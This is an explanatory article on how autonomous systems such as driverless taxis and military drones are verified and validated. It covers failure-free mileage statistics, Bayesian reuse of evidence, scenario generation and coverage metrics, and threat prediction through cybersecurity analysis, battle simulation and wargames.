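# Simulation and threat prediction in the verification and validation of autonomous systems

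## Why can an autonomous system not be tested until it is proven safe?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, cargo drones, some weapons and AI agents that operate software for a user. Engineers have to find out how such a system behaves before people rely on it, and they do much of this work in simulation. A computer supplies the streets, the weather and the other actors, and the engineers watch how the system responds. Threat prediction means working out in advance what could make the system fail, so that the simulations include it.

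A driverless taxi that serves one city, for example, repeats the same loop many times a second. It locates itself, detects other road users, predicts where they will go, plans a path, and steers or brakes. The scene then changes, partly because of what the taxi has just done, and the loop starts again. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a design of this kind in which a separate monitor examines each plan and either allows it or intervenes.

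Verification checks that this taxi meets its stated requirements, for instance that it can stop within 30 metres from 50 kilometres an hour on a wet road. Validation checks that the taxi and its requirements serve the intended use in the real world. The taxi could pass the braking test and still fail validation, because children in that city run out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead and nobody wrote a requirement to slow down beside parked cars. The system under test is whatever a test examines, whether the whole taxi or only its braking software.

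A threat is any condition or actor that can make the system fail. Some threats are hazards, such as fog, a flooded underpass or a dirty camera, which do not respond to the system. Others are adversaries, who choose their actions based on what they know about the system. An adversary might jam a drone's satellite navigation, or stick a pattern on a stop sign after reading that the pattern makes a self-driving taxi misread the sign. Attacks may therefore become more common because the system handles them badly. An unknown threat is a hazard or adversary that the test designers did not list.

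The designers limit the problem by fixing an operational design domain, which specifies the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which they intend the system to work. Within that domain the taxi meets scenarios, each made up of a scene and the way its actors and conditions change over time. In one scenario, a cyclist might overtake on the inside while the light turns amber and a van pulls out. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a narrow domain holds far too many scenarios to run them all, because the possible combinations of speeds, positions and weather multiply so quickly. Testers can therefore run only a sample of the scenarios, and the important question is how much that sample can prove.

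### Counting miles without a failure

The obvious sample is ordinary driving. Suppose the taxi has the same probability F of failing on every mile, and that what happens on one mile has no influence on the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. This shrinks as n grows, so a long clean record becomes hard to explain if the true failure rate is F or worse. Testers who want confidence C, say 95%, keep driving until a taxi with failure rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance, here 5%, of getting that far:

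(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the distance required at 95% confidence is about 3/F. Showing that the failure rate is below one per million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a failure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies this formula to American road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, which makes F equal to 0.0000000109 and n about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death. The 95% means that cars no safer than the benchmark would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, not that the cars are 95% likely to be safe.

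The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes a trial with no deaths. A trial that allows one death needs about 435 million miles, because the calculation must include the chance of exactly one death as well as the chance of none. Allowing two deaths raises the distance to about 578 million miles. Measuring the death rate, instead of only bounding it, takes even more driving because the relative error of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. To get within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence, testers need (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

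Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is harder still, because testers must distinguish two small death rates. If H is the human rate and L is the cars' lower rate, the required distance is L × (1.645/(H − L))², which rises steeply as the gap between the rates narrows. For cars that are 20% safer, a trial of about 5 billion miles has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or roughly five centuries for the fleet of 100. For cars that are 5% safer, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

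| Miles needed, at 95% confidence, according to Kalra and Paddock | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on it, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

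The table shows that the rarer an event is, the harder it is to test for. Crashes and injuries are common enough for a large fleet to collect evidence about them, and fleets have since begun to do so, though mostly after release. Deaths are so rare that nobody can finish the test before the product goes on sale. The calculation also makes the test look easier than it is, because it treats the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and changed considerably over the next two decades, so a trial lasting centuries would have to keep adjusting its benchmark.

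Everything above assumes a constant failure rate. That may be a tolerable approximation for hazards, as long as the weather and traffic during the test resemble those in later service, but it is not for adversaries. If a drone has flown ten thousand hours with nobody jamming its navigation, another ten thousand such hours will teach its owners nothing about how it responds to jamming. An attacker who finds a trick that works will also use it again, so the failures that follow are not independent.

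### Software that must almost never fail

The problem is older than driverless cars. In 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined it for the software that controls aircraft and other machines on which lives depend. A typical target in that field is a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. This corresponds to one failure in about ten billion hours, so a tester would expect to wait more than a million years to see one. Testing ten copies in parallel reduces the wait to 114,000 years, and testing ten thousand reduces it to 114 years.

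Repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not save enough time to make testing practical. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after its first bug was removed, and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending that trend to the target, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

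Redundancy looks more promising, but it relies on versions of a program failing independently, which testers cannot establish at the level they need. If three teams each write a version and the versions vote, the system fails only when two are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the testers would go on assuming independence and estimate a failure rate several hundred times too low. The taxi's monitor raises the same worry, because it protects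 the passengers only if it does not fail in the same fog as the planner.

Ashmore (2014), writing from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he thought this was unlikely to be practical in every case. Reliability is also somewhat easier to measure for cars than for aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, human driving causes about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, just above the 10⁻⁷ threshold below which Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable. This leaves some room for making better use of evidence.

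### Letting earlier evidence count

The zero-failure formula leaves out what engineers learned about the taxi before its first mile. By then they have reviewed the design, run simulations and perhaps proved mathematically that a simple emergency-stop unit does what it should. Bayesian inference is the standard way to include such knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior over all failure rates, and with few or no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor chose without evidence.

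*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of prior belief. An example is 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal, together with a lower limit on the failure rate any real vehicle could achieve. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method's result is the least favourable answer that any of them gives to the question at hand.

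If the record has no failures, the worst prior places the 90% exactly at the goal, g, rather than below it. It places the other 10% at p, the lowest failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out, which takes the most miles to detect. Each mile without a failure shifts the odds slightly in favour of the goal, and after n miles the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(n(p − g)).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and g at a hundredth of it. Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence, which means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who begins with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, has to multiply the odds by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who begins with 10% confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who begins at even odds needs about 273 million, almost exactly what the classical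 formula gives.

The reduction in testing is real, but it depends on confidence that the assessor must justify beforehand. Being 90% sure that a new taxi is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a bold position. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from safety units simple enough for conventional verification, and from the record of how often similar systems, similarly checked, later proved sound. For a taxi whose perception comes from machine learning, the claim seems defensible only if the simple unit can bring the car to a safe stop in nearly every situation that the learned part gets wrong. The method also cannot support a claim better than the engineering goal, however many miles the taxi drives without incident, because the assessor started with no belief about anything beyond that goal.

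To support a bound of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 186 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion miles if there has been one. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against the assessor's prior belief. Under conservative inference, strong prior belief therefore reduces the mileage needed while there are no deaths, but loses much of that benefit after one.

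### When the car or the city changes

A trial of many years relies on the vehicle staying the same, but companies update their software while they test, and a retrained neural network may behave differently in scenes that the old one handled well. Driving conditions change too. Miles driven in a dry summer provide little evidence about safety in winter, and a taxi that learned the habits of drivers in one city may encounter different habits in the next. A strict count of test miles would restart at zero with every software release and every new city, while a generous one would carry over all the old miles.

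Zhao and colleagues calculated how far evidence of safety carries over to a new city or a new software version. Suppose the taxi has its 69 million clean miles in the old city, and the assessor wants to make the same claim for the new one. If she is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, she needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, she needs another 19 million. If she is 80% sure, she needs 170 million, which is more than the old city required. The old city required fewer because she had a direct 90% belief that the taxi met the engineering goal there, whereas for the new city she has only the comparison. Her remaining doubt is that the taxi could be superb in the old city and unacceptable in the new one. Clean miles in the old city are consistent with that possibility, so beyond a certain point, more of them make the claim for the new city harder to support.

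*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a smaller and more realistic example, in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Even with this change to easier conditions, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less.

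Old records can also mislead by leaving out detail. A log may record that the taxi's monitor was wrong but not whether it braked for nothing or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they mean to be cautious.

### What simulation supplies, and what it assumes

Simulation removes the constraints that make road testing impractical. Engineers can simulate the child between the parked cars whenever they like, while a test driver might wait years to encounter her. They can run the scene a thousand times, changing one thing each time, such as the child's speed or the height of the sun, without hurting anyone. Simulation also covers far more distance in the same time. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in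 simulation. A million simulated copies of an aircraft could complete Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours in a little over a year.

Simulation set-ups differ in how much of the real system they include. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the system's program on ordinary computers inside a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the system's physical computer, and sometimes its sensors or brakes, to that simulated world. Live-virtual-constructive testing, common in the armed forces, combines real equipment in the field, people operating simulated equipment, and fully simulated forces, so one real drone can fly in a battle with hundreds of participants.

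Most of what follows concerns closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. The alternative is to replay a recording. But if the taxi's monitor brakes and nothing happens, the recording cannot show whether the braking was necessary, because it does not include what would have happened if the taxi had driven on. Somebody has to construct that future, including how the cyclist and the van would have reacted, and Salako and Muhammad note that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive.

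A simulated mile is as informative as a real one only if the models of sensors, roads and other people are close enough to the originals. The difference between them, called the reality gap, is hard to measure. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that developers may have tuned decision software to run in real time, in which case a faster simulation is less realistic. It recommends using simulation to complement live testing, not to replace it.

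To turn simulated failures into a risk, engineers also need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road. In ordinary driving, scenarios occur at their natural frequency, so the failures that testers see are the ones that passengers would meet. This is no longer true when engineers choose the scenarios. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues recall a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A simulation that finds hundreds of such faults may leave the taxi hardly any safer.

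A simulator can test an autonomous taxi only in scenarios that its engineers, or the programs they wrote to generate scenes, have supplied. On a real street, the taxi can run into a threat that nobody thought of, and it probably will if it drives long enough.

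## Where do test scenarios come from, and how is their coverage counted?

Engineers who test road vehicles describe scenarios at three levels of detail, to get from a description in words to one that a simulator can run. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer defined these levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario turns that description into parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario sets a single value for every parameter, and a simulator can run a scenario only at this level.

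Suppose a car cuts in front of the taxi. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, includes this scenario in words. As Tenbrock, König and colleagues explain in *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), the car under test drives at a constant speed, and another car in the next lane moves over in front of it. The regulation leaves the numbers to the manufacturer and to the technical service that carries out the approval tests. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions one car manufacturer that wrote its own logical scenarios from the regulation. For the taxi, with invented figures, the other two levels might look like this:

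| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi's speed | 30–60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Other car's speed | 20–60 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 5–40 m | 12 m |
| Time the other car takes to change lanes | 2–6 s | 3 s |

In the concrete scenario, the taxi closes the gap at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres a second, so it has about 2.2 seconds before it hits the other car. If the other car were travelling at 45 km/h instead of 30, the taxi would have more than eight seconds. To turn the scenario into a test, the engineers add the behaviour they expect, for instance that the taxi brakes and does not touch the other car.

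A scenario can lose some of its meaning when its description in words is converted to numbers. The four parameters above cannot describe a driver who starts to move over, hesitates and swerves back, although the words "cuts in" would include him. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, identifies the same mismatch between the verbal and parameterized descriptions of operational design domains as a major source of gaps in specifications.

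### Recorded traffic and crash reports

The most direct way to find realistic values is to watch real traffic. Tenbrock and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings of motorways near Cologne that covers about 110,000 vehicles and 44,500 kilometres of driving. Drivers do not notice the drone, so they drive normally. The researchers searched each vehicle's track for moments when the car ahead braked or another car cut in, kept those that fitted the regulation, and turned them into more than 340 concrete scenarios for two open-source simulators.

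Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few unusual events. The highD recordings have no crashes, no pedestrians crossing the road and hardly any stationary vehicles, and no car ahead ever brakes to a standstill. The regulation calls for tests with all of these. It also applied only up to 60 km/h at the time, and most of the traffic the drone filmed was faster. More filming would capture more unusual events, but the rarest would still take a very long time to appear, as they do in road testing. Analysts can still look for gaps in existing recordings. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorts recorded drives by their features and lists the combinations that could occur but were never recorded, though only for features that somebody has already named.

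Crash reports supply events that traffic recordings lack. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to turn such reports into simulator scripts for scenarios including head-on collisions in poor visibility and cars running red lights. In most cases, the simulated scenes produced as many traffic violations as human assessors expected from the reports.

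Crash reports are a limited source of test scenarios because they mostly record human drivers' mistakes. A driverless taxi may easily avoid a crash that a human driver caused by falling asleep, but stop suddenly for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus. Near misses usually go unreported. Crashes are also difficult to reconstruct when the taxi makes its own decisions, because it may brake two seconds earlier than the original driver did and avoid the crash. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports that testers cannot fully replicate the scenarios they want with a fixed driving policy, because they have little control over how the car under test moves.

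### Working from the design

Experts can also start from how the system works, before it has driven anywhere. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats the taxi as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then diagram the controllers, look for commands that could be unsafe, and ask what might cause a controller to give them.

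The search for unsafe commands shows how the method produces scenarios. The analysts take one command and consider four ways in which it could go wrong. For the taxi's braking command, when another car cuts in, they might write:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when the taxi needs it | The gap is closing and the taxi does not brake |
| It causes danger itself | The taxi brakes hard for a car that has only drifted towards the line, with a lorry close behind |
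| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The taxi brakes only when the other car is fully in its lane |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The taxi releases the brakes while the other car is still slowing down |

Next, the analysts ask why the taxi might brake too late. Perhaps its software assigns a car to a lane only when the car's centre crosses the line. A car that takes eight seconds to change lanes would then be partly in front of the taxi for several seconds while the software still placed it in the adjacent lane. The logical scenario above only covers lane changes of up to six seconds, so the analysts would have a reason to extend its range.

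STPA can uncover a problem like this without crash data, but the result depends on the analysts. If they leave a controller out of the diagram, such as a remote operator who can also stop the taxi, they will miss the scenarios in which two sets of commands conflict. STPA also does not estimate how often a scenario occurs. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) notes that STPA can generate a very large number of scenarios, of which only a small portion are edge cases (rare situations at the boundaries of the operational design domain).

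### Scenarios from language models

Language models can produce scenarios much faster than experts, but they make mistakes in translation. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) used a language model to turn descriptions of dangerous situations into simulator code. Across 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% had correct syntax, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% were complete. *TrafficAlign* (2026) compared 120 machine-converted scenario descriptions with versions prepared by hand and found invented content in 13 of the machine conversions.

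A scenario with invented content may run without errors but test something other than what was requested. Some developers therefore have a language model propose scenarios and use ordinary software to check them. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), the model uses evidence from a simulated failure to propose variants of it. Fixed rules reject variants with missing or unsupported details, and the simulator then shows whether the remaining variants still fail in the same way.

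In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) used two models to look for collisions. The smaller "student" model wrote ten scenarios at a time, and the larger "teacher" model gave it new directions whenever progress stalled. Each scenario lasted up to a minute and had two cars besides the one under test. Every ten seconds, each of the two received a new target speed and one of eight positions around the car under test. The researchers ran the procedure ten times with the car under test aiming for 60 miles an hour and ten times with it aiming for about 48, which gave roughly 4,500 scenarios at each speed.

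On average, 90.8% of the scenarios ended in a collision. The rate was 79.1% for PAFOT, a conventional search program that uses the same eight positions, and 64.0% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator. PAFOT still found more collisions per hour of simulated driving, 179 compared with 136, though its results varied more from run to run.

It is less clear that the teacher helped. At the higher speed, 92.6% of the scenarios that the student wrote without guidance ended in a collision, compared with 90.8% of those it wrote with guidance. This is not a fair test of the teacher, which gave guidance only when the search was going badly, and Ghazal and colleagues do not claim that it is. But because the collision rate was also high without guidance, it cannot simply be credited to the teacher.

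A collision is also weak evidence about a car's software if no driver could have avoided it. Ghazal and colleagues counted a collision as avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the car had either five metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. By this rough test, 80% of collisions at the lower speed were avoidable, but only 40% at the higher speed. The car under test was running the simulator's built-in autopilot on highway lanes in sunshine. Even under these limited conditions, there are far too many possible scenarios to test them all. With speeds grouped into bands of ten miles an hour, two cars with six instructions each can follow about a billion trillion different scripts.

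Hodge and colleagues compared test scenarios written by a language model with randomly generated ones, using a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a round room full of obstacles. Each method produced 512 scenarios, and the robot attempted each one 50 times. The model's scenarios caused more failures and collisions than the random ones and varied more in how far the robot had to travel, but they covered less of the range of possible layouts. The model tended to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions, usually in recognisable shapes such as circles and blocking lines, and it usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and tiles. Sometimes it exceeded the limit of ten obstacles in its instructions. Hodge and colleagues conclude that model-written scenarios should supplement random ones, which seems right, because a language model is good at inventing situations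 that look difficult to a person, but a robot may also fail in layouts with no recognisable pattern.

### Counting what the tests have covered

Testers have to decide when they have enough scenarios, wherever the scenarios come from. They cannot judge this by the number they have run, because there is no limit to how many they could run. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, follow earlier researchers in asking for a coverage percentage that can realistically reach 100%. That requires a finite list of things to cover. Testers can take the list from the operational design domain, the system's requirements or the scenario's parameters, and a set of tests may cover much of one list but little of another. The field has no agreed definition of coverage, which *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure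 Records* lists as a limitation of its method.

To cover the operational design domain, testers label their scenarios with the conditions it allows, such as rain or darkness, and check that every type of scenario occurs under every condition. De Gelder and colleagues choose a target number n for each pairing of a label with a type of scenario, and count no more than n scenarios towards it:

coverage = (sum of the smaller of n and the number of scenarios found, over all pairings) / (n × number of pairings).

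Suppose the target is ten cases for each combination of event and condition, and the taxi's testers have 40 cut-ins at night, 4 cut-ins in rain, 10 cases of sudden braking at night and none in rain. Each combination counts for at most ten, so the 30 extra cut-ins at night do not make up for the missing cases in rain. Coverage is (10 + 4 + 10 + 0)/40, or 60%.

Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test checks. The tests in Regulation 157 fall into six groups: lane keeping, a blocked lane, following another vehicle, a car cutting in, a car ahead moving out of the lane, and the sensors' field of view. A manufacturer could cover all six with six tests, even if the cut-in test were a gentle one, with the car entering 40 metres ahead. The score also does not fall if a requirement, such as slowing down beside parked cars, was never written. Menzel and colleagues think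 it is impossible to write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles. *WM-Cov* (2026) cites work that extends the list to driving skills, traffic rules and the handling of conditions outside the operational design domain.

### Pairs and triples

Parameter coverage depends heavily on whether testers count single values or combinations. Chandra Shekar and Arab varied five parameters in their simulations, including the car's speed and a pedestrian's angle of approach. They divided the ranges into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, and reported 100% coverage after more than 1,000 runs because each value had appeared at least once. Nine well-chosen runs would also have reached 100%, since no parameter had more than nine values. The values can form 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 runs can include at most 7% of them. They also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as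 critical, which is more informative but depends on whether they identified the right ones.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, which would take more than 18 years to test at one minute each. Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of values, or every triple, appear in at least one test.

| What the tests must include | How many there are | Fewest tests that could be enough |
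|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every triple of values | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Two parameters with five values each have 25 pairs of values, and one test can include only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. With ten parameters, the same test also includes one pair of values from each of the other 44 pairs of parameters, which keeps the total low. Sets of exactly 25 tests for pairs, or 125 for triples, exist only for six parameters or fewer. Ten parameters require somewhat more, but 50 tests are enough to cover all the pairs.

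Pairwise testing is based on the assumption that one value, or two together, will cause a failure regardless of the other parameters. If the taxi misses a cut-in whenever the sun is low and the road is wet, a pairwise set will find the failure, but it may not if the other car also has to be white. Three parameters have 125 combinations of values, and 50 tests include at most 50 of them. Unless the testers have reason to suspect it, a failure that needs one particular combination therefore has at most a 40% chance of appearing. Covering every triple would find this failure but could miss one that needs four conditions.

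The method also assumes that the taxi behaves much the same between the chosen values as it does at them. If the testers try gaps of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, they will not see a failure that occurs only between 13 and 15. The risk is reasonable for a simple braking program but larger for a neural network, whose output can change abruptly. Menzel and colleagues make the related criticism that combinatorial methods generate tests systematically but do not establish what level of coverage would be meaningful.

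### What would be enough?

The US Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook distinguishes the quality of tests from their quantity. Quality means that each test is realistic enough, and quantity means that there are enough different tests to show how the system performs across the conditions it may meet. Repeating one test many times shows only how much the result varies. The guidebook defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system, and calls testing adequate when it samples those conditions comprehensively and thoroughly.

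For a military system, those conditions include weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions, and the guidebook estimates that they could easily form billions to trillions of combinations. It warns that a machine-learning component may have no underlying physical model that testers could use to predict its output in untested conditions. It also distinguishes coverage of conditions from code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that run during a test. A test in sunny weather could run every instruction in a taxi's software and still leave its behavior in fog untested.

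The guidebook gives no percentage at which testing becomes adequate. It recommends starting with large batches of cheap simulations to find where the system's performance begins to break down, then running the expensive, realistic tests there. This is sensible for hazards if the cheap simulations are accurate enough to find those places. Any coverage figure is less reassuring when there is an adversary, because he can look for the combinations that the testers left out.

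All these figures measure coverage of a list, so 100% means only that the tests have included everything on it. Nobody can calculate what percentage of the situations the taxi will meet are on the list, because nobody has a complete list of those situations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives as a first requirement that the tests cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

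De Gelder and colleagues applied their coverage measures to the same motorway recordings that Tenbrock and colleagues had used, and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios of ten types. With a target of ten scenarios per pairing, they reached 100% coverage for 18 labels. But the labels described only the surrounding vehicles and their movements, so the figure does not measure coverage of conditions such as rain or darkness.

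They also found that at least one of their ten types applied during about 75% of the recorded driving time. The rest of the time, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list, or there was no other vehicle. Adding an eleventh type, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would raise the figure to 100% without any new recordings. If the drone had filmed a car swerving around a mattress on an otherwise empty motorway, those seconds would count as covered under the new type.

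## How are future threats predicted and turned into tests?

Engineers have to test against threats that nobody has met yet, as well as those already described in traffic recordings and crash reports. They forecast new threats by analysing the system's weak points, modelling an opponent's weapons from intelligence, questioning experts, or simulating many possible futures. Each approach produces a threat model, which ideally describes what a threat can do, how it does it and how often it will occur. The frequency estimate is usually the weakest part, because a new threat has no record to base it on.

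### What could an attacker reach?

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for road vehicle cybersecurity, sets out a procedure for threat analysis and risk assessment. Analysts start with a description of the vehicle's electronics, including the data that passes between components and every connection to the outside. They list the assets, which are the parts or data whose loss or corruption would do harm, and describe that harm. They then work out who could cause it and by what steps.

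Each threat gets two ratings. The impact rating covers harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy. The feasibility rating reflects how hard the attack is, and analysts can base it on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker would need. The company combines the two into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with someone such as an insurer, or accept it. For the driverless taxi, one line of the analysis might look like this, with invented entries:

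| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The position that the taxi calculates from satellite signals |
| Damage | The taxi places itself on a parallel road and turns into a pedestrian street |
| Threat | Somebody transmits false satellite signals near the taxi |
| Attack path | Buy a programmable radio, follow the taxi, overpower the real signal, shift the position gradually |
| Impact | Severe, because people could die |
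| Feasibility | Medium, because the radio is cheap but the attacker needs skill and has to stay close |
| Risk and decision | 4 out of 5; reduce it by checking the position against cameras and a map |

The output is a ranked list of attacks and a set of security requirements, and testers can turn each entry into a logical scenario. Here the parameters would include the strength of the false signal, how fast the position drifts and the distance between the two roads. The taxi passes the test if it detects the mismatch between its camera data and its satellite position, and stops somewhere safe.

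A feasibility rating describes how hard an attack is, not how often it will happen. An easy attack may never occur because nobody gains from it. The rating can also go out of date suddenly if somebody publishes a program that automates the skilled part, so the standard calls for companies to keep watching for new information after the analysis. The list of threats also depends on where the analysts look. A team that traces only network connections will miss an attack that uses a pattern stuck on a stop sign, because it needs no access to the taxi's electronics.

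### Enemies built from intelligence

Armed forces need to know how a system would perform against weapons they have never faced and may know only from photographs, intercepted signals or captured parts. One widely used tool is the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory maintains. Analysts use it to simulate battles by combining models of aircraft, ships, radars, missiles and radio links.

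Modellers start with intelligence estimates of what the opponent's equipment can do, how much of it there is and how its crews use it. They turn these estimates into simulated units, each with its own movement, sensors, weapons and decision rules. They place the units on a map, give both sides a mission, and add the system under test, either as a simplified model or by connecting its real decision software. The simulation then runs many times, with random draws determining events such as whether a radar detects a drone on a given sweep. Analysts use the log of events to calculate measures such as the share of missions the drone survives.

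Those results can depend heavily on a number that is known only roughly from intelligence. Suppose a drone flies towards a missile battery at 250 metres a second and has to get within 15 kilometres to release decoys before the crew fires. The crew needs 90 seconds after detection, during which the drone covers 22.5 kilometres. The drone can therefore release the decoys in time only if the radar first detects it at 37.5 kilometres or less. An intelligence estimate of "30 to 50 kilometres" for the radar's range allows both success and failure. Ten thousand runs with the range fixed at 40 kilometres would give a very precise answer, but the real range may be different, so the analysts should vary the range as well.

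A missile crew's behaviour is harder to estimate than the missile's range. Analysts usually base the rules for a simulated crew on the opponent's manuals and past exercises, so the simulated crew fights as they expect. A real crew might do something they didn't expect, such as switching off its radar and waiting.

### Games and expert scenarios

A wargame replaces those rules with human players. The organisers describe a situation, give each side forces and objectives, and let the players choose their moves. Umpires or a computer determine the results, and the players move again. An enemy player might send a wave of cheap drones to use up the defender's missiles before the main attack, even though the model didn't include that tactic.

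The organisers learn which decisions caused trouble and the reasons players gave for them. They do not learn how often players would make those decisions, because a game follows a single path and different players might have taken another. Engineers can write the cheap-drone attack as a scenario, then use simulation to vary the number of drones and the delay before the main attack.

Experts can also write scenarios without playing them out. In *Scenarios for Trusted Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Pincombe distinguishes predictive scenarios from preparatory ones. A predictive scenario describes a situation that planners expect to face. Planners may need a great many of them, and a system built around them does badly if the predictions are wrong. War makes prediction harder because "enemies tend to change themselves to make your predictions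 wrong." A preparatory scenario covers an uncertainty that matters whatever causes it. For example, the oil company Shell did not predict the 1970s oil embargo, but it had prepared for a supply shortage.

Pincombe recommends a process similar to the Delphi method for finding the uncertainties that matter. Experts answer open questions anonymously. The organisers summarise the answers and send them back with revised questions, and the experts can change their minds. The questions become more numerical with each round, and it usually takes at least three rounds to reach agreement or establish that there is none. For a study of future land warfare, the researchers asked 93 experienced military experts from every corps of the Australian Army, as well as 25 staff college students.

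The result is a small set of critical variables with ranges, much like a logical scenario, and planners choose points or regions within the ranges as scenarios. An option is robust if it copes with every scenario without changes, and "plastic" if it can adapt to every scenario. Testers can run the autonomous system itself at each point if it is a program, but if it is a physical machine they need a model of it, which may add errors.

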